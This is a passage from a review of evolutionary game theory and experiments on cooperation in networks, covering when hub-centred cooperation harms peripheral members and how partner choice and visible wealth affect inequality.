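| 1,000 | 24.2 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 55 | 167.5 |
| Limit | 23 | 0 | 0 | 52.8 | Grows without limit |

In the club of 106 members, if everyone cooperated at a benefit of twice the cost, peripheral members would suffer large losses. But selection would not favour cooperation at that ratio, because the critical benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 3.3. Selection favours cooperation that harms the periphery when b/c is between 3.3 and 17.5. With 1,000 peripheral nodes, this range is 0.28 to 167.5.

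Death-birth updating greatly narrows the range of conditions under which harmful cooperation can spread. For large n, selection never favours pp- or pf-goods, and for ff-goods the critical ratio tends to 4m(2m − 1)/(m − 1). With 100 peripheral nodes, the critical ratio is about 91, far above the no-harm ratio, so cooperation spreads only if everyone gains from it. Harmful cooperation can still spread in larger clubs. With 1,000 peripheral nodes and b/c = 100, selection favours cooperation even though each peripheral node has a net loss of about 40 percent of c.

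On other networks, death-birth updating offers little more protection than pairwise comparison. McAvoy and colleagues joined several stars by linking all their hubs to one another. With five stars of n members each, the critical ratio for ff-goods at large n is about 3.3/n under pairwise comparison and 3.5/n under death-birth updating, so under either rule a good can spread even if its cost far exceeds its benefit. A hub's wealth presumably matters again under death-birth updating because hubs compete with the peripheral nodes of other stars to replace a neighbouring hub's strategy.

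### Why pp-goods spread only if everyone gains

The critical ratio for pp-goods is never between 0 and 1, which can be shown without coalescence times. Suppose b is at most c. A cooperator with k neighbours loses ck and gains at most bk, so its payoff cannot exceed 0. A defector loses nothing, so its payoff cannot fall below 0. In every mixture of strategies, each defector therefore does at least as well as the most successful cooperator. McAvoy and colleagues show that selection then cannot favour cooperators under pairwise comparison, death-birth or imitation updating.

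Selection can therefore favour pp-goods only if b exceeds c, and universal cooperation then gives every member a positive payoff. This argument fails for ff- and pf-goods because a hub pays c only once. If enough of its neighbours cooperate, the hub earns more than 0 even when b is smaller than c, and other members then copy it.

Averaging payoffs over links weakens the hub's influence but does not prevent harm. Under pairwise comparison with averaged payoffs, selection never favours pp- or pf-goods, which harm nobody when b exceeds c, but it can still favour ff-goods, which can harm members even then. On a star of 100 members, averaging raises the critical b/c ratio for ff-goods from 0.06 to 3.2, but peripheral nodes still need a ratio of 99 to break even.

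### Stronger selection

Under weak selection, "favoured" can mean very little. If new strategies appear rarely, a population spends nearly all its time in either universal cooperation or universal defection. The share of time in universal cooperation is

ρ_C / (ρ_C + ρ_D),

where ρ_C is the fixation probability of a lone cooperator and ρ_D that of a lone defector. The share is one half without selection, and weak selection moves it only slightly. If this were the whole effect, harmful cooperation would be little more common than chance would make it.

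McAvoy and colleagues therefore calculated what happens under stronger selection on a star of 500 members, with ff-goods, pairwise comparison and c = 1. At the most favourable intensity of selection they found:

| b | Hub's payoff | Each peripheral node's payoff | Total payoff | Time in universal cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 997 | About −1 | 500 | About 66% |
| 0.1 | 48.9 | About −1 | −450 | About 64% |

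The payoffs shown are for universal cooperation. A share of 66 percent means a lone cooperator's strategy takes over almost twice as often as a lone defector's. In the second row, the population spends nearly two thirds of its time in universal cooperation, even though this makes 499 of its 500 members worse off and reduces total payoff.

Stronger selection does not always help cooperation, however. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, examined birth-death updating, in which all members compete to reproduce and the winner's offspring replaces a random neighbour. On a star of ten members with ff-goods, b = 5 and c = 1, weak selection favoured defection. Intermediate selection favoured cooperation, although universal cooperation gives the hub a payoff of 44 and each peripheral node −0.44. Under very strong selection,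 a lone cooperator rarely took over, because it earns −c and hardly ever reproduces, so the hub never gets enough cooperating neighbours to become rich. Selection must therefore be weak enough for the first cooperators to spread by chance, but strong enough to favour cooperation later.

On a star network of 2,000 members, at the most favorable selection intensity, a lone cooperator took over nearly 140 times as often as it would have without selection. The calculation assumes that new strategies arise during reproduction, which usually places the first cooperator at the hub. Without selection, a cooperator would then take over only about once in two million attempts, so even with the increase it took over only about once in 14,000.

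The same study shows that results for weak selection can mislead even on a regular network. Under weak selection, dividing a gift among all neighbours has the same critical ratio as giving all of it to one neighbour at random. On a ring of ten members with b = 4, c = 1 and death-birth updating, selection of any strength favours cooperation if members divide their gifts, but strong selection favours defection if they give to one neighbour at random. This is because a defector who receives a whole gift earns 4, while the cooperator competing with it earns at most 3. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* makes the general point that in finite populations, results for weak selection need not hold when selection is stronger.

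### Why tit-for-tat can make harm more likely

If a repeated game continues after each round with probability λ (lambda), it lasts 1/(1 − λ) rounds on average. Tit-for-tat players copy each neighbour's previous move, so they stop giving to defectors after the first round. McAvoy and colleagues find that, in any mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, a higher λ never lowers a tit-for-tat player's payoff per round and never raises a defector's. Tit-for-tat can therefore take over under a wider range of conditions than unconditional cooperation.

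The star of 500 with ff-goods, b = 2 and c = 1, illustrates the effect. Let λ = 0.9, which means ten rounds on average. A lone tit-for-tat player at the periphery loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so it averages −0.1 per round. The defecting hub receives 2 in the first round and averages 0.2, so its lead over the newcomer shrinks from 3 to 0.3. A lone peripheral defector among tit-for-tat players gains no comparable advantage, because the other peripheral nodes keep giving to the hub, which still averages about 995 per round.

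Reciprocity lets selection favour harmful cooperation in cases where it otherwise would not. It does not reduce the losses, because when everyone plays tit-for-tat, payoffs per round are the same as under unconditional cooperation. Reciprocity even allows cooperation on a star under death-birth updating if b/c is large enough.

One might expect a peripheral node to cooperate out of self-interest when the hub can retaliate. But the hub can only withhold its own gift, which is worth b/(N − 1) to each peripheral node. Continuing to cooperate pays only if

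λb/(N − 1) > c.

This condition is stricter than the one for a peripheral node to avoid a loss, so a peripheral node harmed by universal cooperation has no selfish reason to cooperate and does so only because it has copied the hub.

If a behaviour is pairwise mutually beneficial, meaning that nobody loses on any link, the spread of tit-for-tat cannot harm anyone. McAvoy and colleagues also prove that selection favours tit-for-tat for every such behaviour if λ is close enough to 1. For ff-goods, whether repetition is safe therefore depends on neighbours' degrees as well as on b and c.

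### When random changes are frequent

The critical ratio also assumes that new strategies are rare. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, examined the opposite case, in which members mostly change strategy for reasons unrelated to payoffs and only occasionally imitate a neighbour. Under pairwise comparison and weak selection, the donation game then favours cooperators only if

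(b − c)/(b + c) > (κ + 1)/(κ − 1),

where κ (kappa) is halfway between the average degree and the average degree of members' neighbours. On the five-member star κ is 2.5, so the right-hand side is 2.33. The left-hand side is always below 1, and the right-hand side is above 1 whenever κ exceeds 1, so selection favours defectors however large the benefit. In simulations where 90 percent of updates were random changes, the Prisoner's Dilemma still favoured defection under stronger selection.

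Their condition covers pp-goods, but harmful cooperation doesn't spread with ff-goods in this limit either. If strategies change at random most of the time, the hub's donors are no more likely to cooperate when the hub cooperates than when it defects. A cooperating hub then receives no more than a defecting one, but it still pays c and helps the neighbours it competes with. Harmful cooperation can therefore spread only if strategies persist long enough for the hub's neighbours to copy the hub.

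Between these extremes, the strength of selection also affects which behaviour is favoured. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) includes simulations of ff- and pp-goods with random changes of strategy, in which stronger selection shifts the point where selection switches from favouring one behaviour to favouring the other.

### A fixed population with fixed links

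McAvoy and colleagues keep the number of members and their links constant. On the star of 500 with b = 0.1, universal cooperation lowers the population's total payoff by 450 units, but the population never shrinks. If payoffs determined how many members survive or reproduce, such a population might decline or die out, and populations of defectors might replace it. The model also idealises the goods. A park, for example, is a pf-good while it has few visitors, but each visitor benefits less when it is crowded.

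The model's fixed links matter most for the peripheral nodes, which can change their behavior but not their partners. On a star with ff-goods, a peripheral node that cut its only link and stopped giving would earn 0 instead of nearly −c, and the hub would lose a donor.

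## What experiments with people on fixed networks show

Experiments on fixed networks have not shown that people cooperate more on heterogeneous networks, although simulations suggest that they should. Well-connected participants do seem to earn more, as the payoff formulas imply.

### Cooperation on a lattice and a heterogeneous network

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the most direct test of Santos and Pacheco's result. In December 2011, 1,229 students from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma online. On a square lattice, 625 students each had four neighbours. The other 604 played on a heterogeneous network, where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16 and followed a power law with γ = 2.7, so more than half of them had only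 two neighbours.

In each round, every student chose either to cooperate or to defect, and the choice applied to all neighbours. On each link, two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector who met a cooperator earned 10, and everyone else earned 0. This is the lenient game that Santos and Pacheco used, with T at about 1.43, a value at which cooperation dominated their simulated scale-free networks.

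Among the students, cooperation fell on both networks, quickly from about 60 percent to 40 percent and then slowly to about 30 percent by the end of 51 rounds. The share of rounds in which each student cooperated had almost the same distribution on both networks. Cooperation showed no significant trend with degree, but the estimates for hubs are imprecise because so few students were hubs. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), a later analysis of the data, puts the final level at about 35 percent on both networks.

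Suri and Watts (2011) found in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* that the shape of the network made no significant difference to average contributions in a public goods game. But everyone in each 24-member network had the same number of neighbours, so the experiments did not test the effect of hubs.

### What the students responded to

Students' next choices depended on what they had just done and on how many of their neighbours had cooperated. On the heterogeneous network, students who had just cooperated did so again with a probability of about 0.48 if none of their neighbours had cooperated and 0.60 if all of them had. After defecting, the probability of cooperating was about 0.3 whatever the neighbours had done. The earnings differences that students saw around them did not predict their choices.

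Four of the same researchers had predicted the outcome in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). They gave simulated players the behaviour people had shown in earlier experiments, and cooperation settled at the same level on very different networks as it did in a population where everyone meets everyone.

However, the students could not see how rich the hubs were. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed each student their neighbours' earnings per link, multiplied by the student's own number of links. For example, if a neighbour with two links earned 10 points, a student with five links saw 25. This display removed the advantage that a hub gets from having many links. Cooperators also fared badly without that advantage in Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations.

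The experiment therefore shows that a heterogeneous network does not by itself make people cooperate more, but it doesn't show whether people would copy a hub whose total earnings they could see. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* suggests they might. In groups of 16 on a small lattice, participants who could see their neighbours' earnings imitated the more successful neighbours, and did so more strongly when the difference in earnings was larger.

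### Earnings and the number of neighbours

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues report how often students with different degrees cooperated, but not how much they earned. A rough estimate is possible because cooperation did not vary much with degree. If everyone cooperates 35 percent of the time, independently of one another, a link pays each side an average of

0.35 × (0.35 × 7 + 0.65 × 10) ≈ 3.1 points per round.

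A student with 16 neighbours would then earn about 50 points per round, and a student with two would earn about 6. If earnings were proportional to degree, the Gini coefficient on this network would be about 0.28.

Shi, Romić and colleagues (2020), in *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, measured earnings by degree. They recruited 596 students in Kunming, China, for a public goods game in which everyone shared a pool with their neighbours and each pool multiplied its contents by 4. Participants who contributed paid a total of 5 units per round, spread over all the pools they belonged to.

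Some groups had to divide their contributions evenly, while others could choose how much to put in each pool. Participation started at around 50 percent with even division and above 80 percent with free choice, regardless of the network. One of the three networks had unequal degrees, with half of the members having three neighbours and half having five. With free choice, the median final score was 536 points for those with three neighbours and 788 for those with five. Across all pairings of a participant with three neighbours and one with five, the one with three scored higher in only about 33 of 2,500.

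The gap is close to what the difference in degree would produce on its own. If everyone contributed in all 50 rounds and divided their contributions evenly, participants with three neighbours would finish with an average of about 640 points, and those with five would finish with about 960, including the 50 points they started with. The better-connected group would have 1.5 times as much, compared with 1.47 times in the experiment. Shi and colleagues also found more conditional cooperators among participants with five neighbours, which may have contributed to their higher payoffs.

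### Dividing a resource among neighbours

In *Resource sharing in technologically defined social networks*, Shirado, Iosifidis and colleagues (2019) used a game that resembles ff-goods more closely. In each of 15 rounds, participants received 30 units of spare Wi-Fi capacity that they could not use themselves but could divide among their neighbours as they liked. Their score was the number of units they received from others. The game differs from an ff-good mainly in that donors lost nothing by giving and could favour some neighbours over others.

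In Shirado and colleagues' main experiment, 600 people played on 30 networks of 20 members each. Sharing centrality, their name for the neighbour sum in the payoff formula for ff-goods, was one of the best predictors of a participant's score and predicted it significantly better than degree did.

Shirado and colleagues separated the two in a smaller experiment with 150 people. They built two 15-member networks with the same degrees but different links. On network A, members with one neighbour were linked only to hubs. On network B, members tended to be linked to others of similar degree.

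| Degree | Members | Neighbour sum, A | Units received, A | Neighbour sum, B | Units received, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.20 | 131 | 0.42 | 270 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.53 | 355 | 1.20 | 427 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 444 | 1.40 | 517 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.17 | 838 | 1.57 | 476 |

The Gini coefficient was 0.41 on network A and 0.19 on network B. On network A, members with five neighbours received over six times as much as members with one neighbour, compared with less than twice as much on network B.

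The three hubs on network A received about 44 percent of all units, compared with the 63 percent they would have received if participants had divided their units equally. The main experiment suggests that this happened because people gave more to neighbours who had been generous to them and less to those who had not. Inequality fell over the rounds as a result, but the remaining inequality still correlated strongly (0.87) with what the network would have produced if people had chosen recipients at random. Letting participants see their neighbours' wealth or number of links did not reduce inequality.

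A participant with a single neighbour on network A had 450 units to give over the whole game and received 131. If giving had been costly and this participant had given everything away, each unit would have needed to be worth about 3.4 times its cost for them to break even. With equal division, it would have needed to be worth 5 times its cost. Reciprocity would have reduced the harm without removing it, provided that people kept giving in the same way when it cost them something.

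### A public good on a star

In *Expectations, Network Centrality, and Public Good Contributions*, Caria and Fafchamps (2017) ran a public goods game on a star network with one hub and seven peripheral members. The participants were male farmers from villages in Maharashtra, India. Each had three 50-rupee notes and decided how many to contribute. For each note contributed, the contributor and each of his neighbours received 30 or 40 rupees, depending on the session.

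This is a pf-good. A contributed note costs the donor a net 20 rupees and gives every neighbour 30, or costs 10 and gives every neighbour 40. The ratio b/c is therefore 1.5 or 4, so nobody loses when everyone contributes equally. The gains are still very uneven:

| Return per note | Hub's gain if everyone contributes one note | Each peripheral member's gain | Hub's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
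| 30 rupees | 190 rupees | 10 rupees | 73% |
| 40 rupees | 270 rupees | 30 rupees | 56% |

At the higher return, the hub could create 280 rupees for its neighbours by giving up 10. Before learning their positions, the farmers stated what they would contribute at the periphery and, for each possible average contribution by the others, as the hub. As hubs, they generally matched the others' average instead of giving more. Groups achieved about half of the possible gains. If the hub had always contributed all three notes, groups would have achieved 82 percent, and the payoff gap between the hub and the others would have been half as large.

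In some sessions, Caria and Fafchamps announced how much the group expected the hub to contribute. Hubs then met that expectation 11.5 percentage points more often, but average contributions did not rise, because about as many farmers had overestimated the expectation as had underestimated it. However, contributions rose by 13 percent in groups whose members had weak ties outside the experiment. Caria and Fafchamps also cite an earlier experiment by Rosenkranz and Weitzel, which used a different public goods game and found that central players contributed less than others.

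### Inequality without hubs

Experiments can produce unequal earnings even when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao (2018), in *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, reanalysed 33 cooperation experiments with 96 conditions. They calculated the Gini coefficient of final earnings in each group and counted how often a given condition had more inequality than its control:

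| Condition with more inequality | Compared with | Comparisons in this direction | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered networks | Random or less clustered networks | 8 of 9 | 0.020 |
| Fixed networks | Randomly reshuffled neighbours | 7 of 7 | 0.008 |
| Fixed networks | Self-chosen neighbours | 14 of 20 | 0.058 |
| Costly punishment | No punishment | 10 of 11 | 0.006 |

Adding a further published study brought the result for self-chosen neighbours to 22 of 28. Making participants' reputations visible had no consistent effect.

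These counts show the direction of the differences but not their size. Tsvetkova and colleagues did not estimate average effects because they think effect sizes depend too much on each experiment's design. Their method also treats every comparison as independent, although several share a control group. Four of the nine comparisons for clustering come from Suri and Watts's experiment. The highest Gini coefficient in the collection was 0.34, lower than the 0.41 on Shirado and colleagues' network A.

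Degree hardly varied in the comparisons of clustered and random networks, where participants all had about four or five neighbours. The only scale-free network in the collection is from Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. Tsvetkova and colleagues used it to compare fixed with reshuffled neighbours, but reshuffling left everyone's degree unchanged, so their results cannot show how much inequality hubs create.

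Because participants had nearly equal numbers of neighbours, most of the inequality must come from differences in behaviour. Tsvetkova and colleagues found some evidence that cooperators prosper together in clusters, and that defectors on fixed networks exploit neighbours who cannot leave. Where punishment was possible, poorer participants punished more in all 11 comparisons. Paying to punish may have made them poorer, or poorer participants may have been more inclined to punish.

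### Sharing with poorer neighbours

People might reduce the inequality that a network creates if they give to poorer neighbours. Chiang (2015), in *Good Samaritans in Networks*, tested this with 162 students in California, in groups of up to 25. The students started with incomes between 10 and 200 tokens and could give tokens to their neighbours for up to ten rounds. Recipients gained one token for each token given, so giving redistributed wealth without creating any.

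| Network | Did inequality fall significantly? |
|---|---|
| Lattice, rich and poor linked | Yes |
| Lattice, people with similar incomes linked | No |
| Scale-free, hubs poor | Yes |
| Scale-free, hubs rich | No |
| Everyone linked to everyone | No |

Sharing did not significantly reduce inequality in the scale-free network with rich hubs, the arrangement that universal cooperation tends to produce. This is probably because a poor hub can receive gifts from many richer neighbours, while a rich hub has to spread its gifts over many poorer ones. But each network had at most seven groups, so a modest reduction could have gone undetected. The students also gave away only 5.4 percent of their income at first and 2.6 percent by the tenth round.

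Chiang assigned incomes at the start, so the rich hubs did not earn theirs from their neighbours' contributions. People might share more or less if they knew their wealth came from their neighbours.

### Hubs that insist on fair offers

In the ultimatum game, hubs can influence their neighbours by refusing bad offers. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of 100. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. The critical and no-harm ratios do not apply to this game because, unlike in a donation game, a generous offer moves money from one player to the other without creating any additional benefit.

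Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, studied groups of 24 proposers and 24 responders. In the main treatments, partners changed every round during the first stage, while the researchers identified the six responders who demanded the highest minimum offers. Everyone then moved to a fixed two-sided network, where proposers were linked only to responders. Each proposer had four neighbours, and Han and colleagues varied the responders' positions:

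- On a regular network, every responder had four neighbours.
- On a heterogeneous network, six responders had seven neighbours and 18 had three. The six most demanding responders occupied either peripheral nodes or the hubs.

When the demanding responders were on the hubs, the average offer over the last ten rounds was 47.9, the highest in any of the three arrangements. This arrangement also had the smallest payoff gap between proposers and responders, and the highest total earnings because fewer offers failed. Offers were lowest on the regular network.

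Most proposers offered about what would have earned them the most given their neighbours' demands in the previous round. A demanding responder on a hub could therefore push seven proposers towards fair offers, rather than the three that a less connected responder could influence. Other responders linked to those proposers then began to demand more too, since they could do so without losing money.

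In an additional treatment, the same people moved from a fixed regular network to a heterogeneous one with the demanding responders on the hubs. The average offer in the last ten rounds rose from 46.9 to 49.5, and the payoff gap fell from 8.0 to 5.0. Experience could explain part of this change, because the heterogeneous network always came second. The main comparison also involves few groups, with 144 responders in six groups of 24 across the three arrangements.

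Han and colleagues measured the gap between two roles, not between hubs and peripheral members, and divided payoffs by the number of neighbours. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that total wealth was more equal across the network. But the result shows that a hub can change its neighbours' behaviour without being richer than they are, a possibility the imitation models leave out.

### ff-goods on a star or rich club

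To test harmful cooperation, an experiment would need a costly gift that neighbours have to share and a network where some members depend on hubs. The donation and public goods experiments above each have some of these features:

| Experiment | Cost of cooperating | Do neighbours share one gift? | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 3 points for each cooperating neighbour | No | 2 to 16 |
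| Shi and colleagues | 5 units in total | Yes, through common pools | 3 or 5 |
| Shirado and colleagues, 15-member networks | None | Yes, as the donor chooses | 1 to 5 |
| Caria and Fafchamps | 20 or 10 rupees per note | No | 1 or 7 |

In all of these games, nobody would be worse off if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected, assuming that Shi and colleagues' participants divide their contributions evenly. No published experiment seems to have used ff-goods on a star or rich club, so the prediction that people will keep cooperating even when cooperation harms most of them remains untested.

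The five-member star with b = 2 and c = 1 would be enough for such a test. The decline in cooperation among Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' students suggests that giving would fade. But students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when their neighbours had cooperated, so a generous hub might keep some peripheral participants giving at a loss. Experimenters could show the hub's total earnings to only some groups to test whether its wealth makes people more likely to copy it.

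## What happens when people choose their own links

On a fixed network, participants who do badly at the periphery can respond only by stopping giving. If they can choose their neighbours, they can also leave a hub that gives them little. But people can also seek out generous or wealthy neighbours, who then gain donors and can become hubs.

### Which neighbours are worth having

With pp- and pf-goods, a cooperator's popularity doesn't reduce what each neighbour receives. If members know who cooperates, cooperators should therefore gain links while defectors lose them. Tsvetkova (2021), in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, cites two experiments in which cooperative participants became hubs in this way. In Frey and van de Rijt's experiment, buyers preferred sellers with a good record, so sellers who cooperated early received a disproportionate share of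 later trade.

With ff-goods, a cooperator with more links is a worse neighbour, so members who consider what they will receive should avoid hubs and link to poorly connected cooperators instead.

On the five-member star with b = 2 and c = 1, each peripheral node loses 0.5 when everyone gives. If two of them form a link with each other, each earns 0.5 instead. They could also both cut their links to the hub and exchange whole gifts, which would earn them 1 each. But neither wants to leave the hub, as the payoffs for one member of the pair show:

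| | Partner keeps its link to the hub | Partner cuts its link to the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Keep own link to the hub | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Cut own link to the hub | 0 | 1 |

The pair face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each member gets a higher payoff by staying linked to the hub, whatever its partner does, because it gives up the same amount however many neighbours share its gift. The new link is enough to end the pair's losses, but the hub still receives half of each of their gifts, and its payoff falls only from 7 to 5. For peripheral nodes, being free to link to each other can therefore matter more than being free to cut links to the hub.

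### Rewiring among people who start equal

*Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality* (Nishi, Shirado and Christakis, 2015) tested how changing links affects wealth when everyone starts with the same amount. The experiment placed 1,529 people in 90 groups of about 17 and gave each person 500 units. In each of 15 rounds, participants could pay 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, which is a pp-good with b/c = 2. Some of them could then add or cut a link, knowing how their neighbours had behaved but not how wealthy they were. The experiment compared nine rewiring rates from 0 to 1, where the rate is the probability that any given pair of participants came up for such a change in a round.

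Wealth was most equal when links changed often. The fitted Gini coefficient was 0.37 with fixed links, and the lowest average Gini coefficient, 0.24, occurred at a rewiring rate of 0.8. The fitted curve rises at the highest rates, but the term that produces this rise is not statistically significant. Average wealth was highest at a rewiring rate of 0.7.

The rewiring rate affected inequality mainly through cooperation. Groups that cooperated more were more equal, and once the analysis accounted for cooperation, the rewiring rate no longer had a significant effect. In groups with fixed links, rich participants tended to have poor neighbours, which Nishi, Shirado and Christakis suggest can happen when persistent cooperators keep paying persistent defectors. Rewiring lets those cooperators cut such links. Tsvetkova and colleagues' comparison of fixed and self-chosen neighbours points in the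 same direction.

However, a lower Gini coefficient need not mean a smaller gap in units. In one session with fixed links, average wealth reached 1,623 units and the Gini coefficient was 0.36. In one session with a rate of 0.7, average wealth reached 4,583 units and the Gini coefficient was 0.20. The average difference in wealth between two participants is twice the Gini coefficient times average wealth, so it was about 1,170 units in the first session and 1,830 in the second.

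### When neighbours can see each other's wealth

Also in 2015, *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks*, by Nishi, Shirado and colleagues, used almost the same game but varied how unequal participants were at the start. The 1,462 participants played for 10 rounds in 80 groups, with about five neighbours each at the start. Endowments always averaged 500 units, but their initial Gini coefficient was 0, 0.2 or 0.4. In some groups, participants could see their neighbours' wealth. Either participant could cut a link, but both had to agree to form a new one.

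When wealth was invisible, the Gini coefficient converged to about 0.16 whatever its starting value. Two neighbours who cooperate in all ten rounds each earn 500 units from their link, as much as the average endowment, so a few such links soon outweigh a head start. Because groups that began equal also ended near 0.16, most of the remaining inequality must have come from differences in behaviour and in the number of neighbours. Still, people who started rich tended to finish richer than those who started poor.

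More of the initial inequality persisted when wealth was visible. Visibility raised the final Gini coefficient by 0.10 in groups that started at 0.4 and by 0.04 in those that started at 0.2, but had no significant effect in groups that started equal. It also lowered cooperation by 21 percentage points and reduced participants' average number of neighbours by about one. Initial inequality had no significant effect on cooperation or the number of neighbours.

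Nishi and colleagues trace the effect on inequality to the behaviour of richer participants. In the most unequal groups, participants who could see that they were richer than their neighbours cooperated less, mainly because rich defectors kept defecting. Their poorer neighbours cooperated more and so fell further behind. In groups that started equal, richer participants cooperated more than poorer ones.

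### When wealthy neighbours can give more

A wealthy neighbour is more attractive if wealth makes their gifts more valuable. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (Melamed, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,080 participants in 40 networks, which had an average of 27 members and about four links per member at the start. In each of 19 rounds, participants gave every neighbour the same amount, between 0 and 50 units. Every three rounds, they could cut one link and propose another, and they could see each candidate's endowment and recent gifts. As in the experiment on visible wealth, new links required mutual consent but cuts did not.

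The experiment combined two treatments:

- **Endowments:** Everyone started with 1,000 units, or endowments averaged 1,000 units with a Gini coefficient of 0.3.
- **Value of gifts:** Every unit given was worth two to the recipient, or its value rose with the donor's endowment. Melamed and colleagues call the second arrangement wealth productivity and compare it to investing in a business with a wealthy partner.

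Participants gave the same amount to all their neighbours, so favouring the wealthy meant giving more when their neighbours were wealthier on average. In the groups where gifts were simply doubled, participants gave less to wealthier neighbours. Melamed and colleagues report that participants gave more to wealthier neighbours under wealth productivity, and the difference between the treatments is significant. But the published coefficients suggest that giving rose with neighbours' wealth only when endowments were also unequal from the start. When endowments were equal, wealth productivity removed most of the tendency to give less to wealthier neighbours.

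Wealth had a clearer effect on the choice of new neighbours. Participants preferred wealthier candidates even when gifts were simply doubled, and this preference was about twice as strong under wealth productivity. Whether participants cut a link depended mostly on how much the neighbour had cooperated. Most participants lost neighbours over time, but wealthy participants lost fewer under wealth productivity, and degrees became more unequal.

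In this experiment, 15.5 percent of participants lost all their links, and the risk was highest when endowments were unequal and wealthy donors' gifts were worth more. People who became isolated in that treatment had cooperated more than those isolated in the other treatments. In a model by Tsvetkova, inequality under partner choice grows mostly because persistent defectors end up alone, but this experiment shows that cooperative people can lose their links too.

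The effect on wealth was smaller than the effect on links. Unequal endowments raised the final Gini coefficient by 0.044. Wealth productivity raised it by 0.016, with a p-value of 0.08, although the gap it caused grew over the rounds. These figures exclude the extra value that wealthy donors' gifts created, so they may understate the inequality participants experienced. The setting also limited how large the effects could be. In a simulation of the game by Melamed and colleagues, 95 percent of Gini coefficients fell between 0.07 and 0.27.

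### When everyone has exactly one partner

Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, removed differences in degree by giving everyone one partner in each of 24 rounds. The 336 participants played in groups of eight. Partners could contribute to a shared pool, which they then split equally. Participants received either 75 or 25 units per round, and each unit they contributed became either 1.7 or 1.3 units. Every group had two participants with each of the four combinations.

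In half of the groups, the researchers assigned partners so that everyone met each type equally often. In the others, participants ranked the types, and an algorithm paired people who wanted each other's type where possible. Participants of the best-off type, with high endowment and high productivity, received 65 percent of all first choices. They mostly chose their own type, so they were paired with each other in 73 percent of rounds. The worst-off participants were paired with their own type in 67 percent of rounds, although it was their first choice in only 17 percent.

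Sorting alone would have made earnings more unequal. If everyone contributed everything, the shares of the pools' output could be calculated from the endowments and productivities:

| | Share of best-off type | Share of worst-off type |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned partners, full contributions (calculated) | 34% | 18% |
| Assigned partners (observed) | 33.6% | 20.2% |
| Own type only, full contributions (calculated) | 42.5% | 11% |
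| Chosen partners (observed) | 51.8% | 9.0% |

The best-off type gained more than sorting would explain, probably because people cooperated more with them. Participants contributed 71 percent of their endowment when their partner was of the best-off type and 51 percent when their partner was of the worst-off. Over the whole game, the best-off earned about 327 units more when participants chose their partners than when partners were assigned, while the worst-off earned 142 fewer. Both differences are significant. The Gini coefficient was 0.44 with chosen partners and 0.24 with assigned ones.

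Total earnings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With full contributions, they would have been the same, because the value of a contribution depends on who makes it and not on who shares it. Partner choice therefore mainly changed who received the gains from cooperation.

Cooperation in this game can harm the richer partner. If a participant with 75 units and low productivity is paired with one of the worst-off type and both contribute everything, each gets back 65 units, so the richer one loses 10 and the poorer one gains 40. This is the reverse of what happens on the star. Choosing a partner lets well-endowed participants avoid such losses, but it deprives poorer ones of their most profitable pairings.

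*Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice* reports an experiment with 500 participants in which free choice again led to segregation and more inequality. Forcing unequal people to form pairs would reduce inequality but also lower cooperation and earnings. Participants who assigned the pairs without playing themselves tended to accept that trade-off. Those who had something to gain preferred arrangements that benefited them.

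### Simulations in which links change

Pathak, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *How strategy environment and wealth shape altruistic behaviour*, modelled people who respond to both their neighbours' behaviour and their wealth. The game is the same pp-good with b/c = 2, played by 50 members who can change their links. Members don't imitate successful neighbours. At one typical setting, a member cooperates with probability

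0.6 + 0.3·tanh(Δw/1000) if most neighbours cooperate,

0.4 − 0.3·tanh(Δw/1000) if most neighbours defect,

where Δw is the neighbours' average wealth minus the member's own. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1. Among cooperators, a much poorer member therefore cooperates 90 percent of the time and a much richer one 30 percent. Among defectors, the figures are 10 and 70 percent. The reasoning is that rich members can afford to lose a link by exploiting generous neighbours, but cooperate among defectors to avoid isolation.

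At this setting, about 59 percent of members cooperated. When members instead copied neighbours using the Fermi function, cooperation soon vanished and inequality ended up higher.

More frequent rewiring hardly changed how many members cooperated, but it affected inequality. When neighbours' behaviour had a moderate influence, as in the formulas above, more rewiring produced more rich defectors with cooperative neighbours, and inequality rose. When that influence was strong, rich members and their neighbours both cooperated. In that case, allowing links to change reduced inequality, but more frequent changes reduced it little further.

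This helps explain why rewiring reduced inequality in the experiment of Nishi, Shirado and Christakis, although rewiring also raised cooperation there and barely changes it in this model. The model also reproduces the experiment's finding that visible wealth increases inequality. But Pathak and colleagues based their rule partly on earlier evidence that rich people are less generous in unequal societies, so the agreement only weakly supports the rule.

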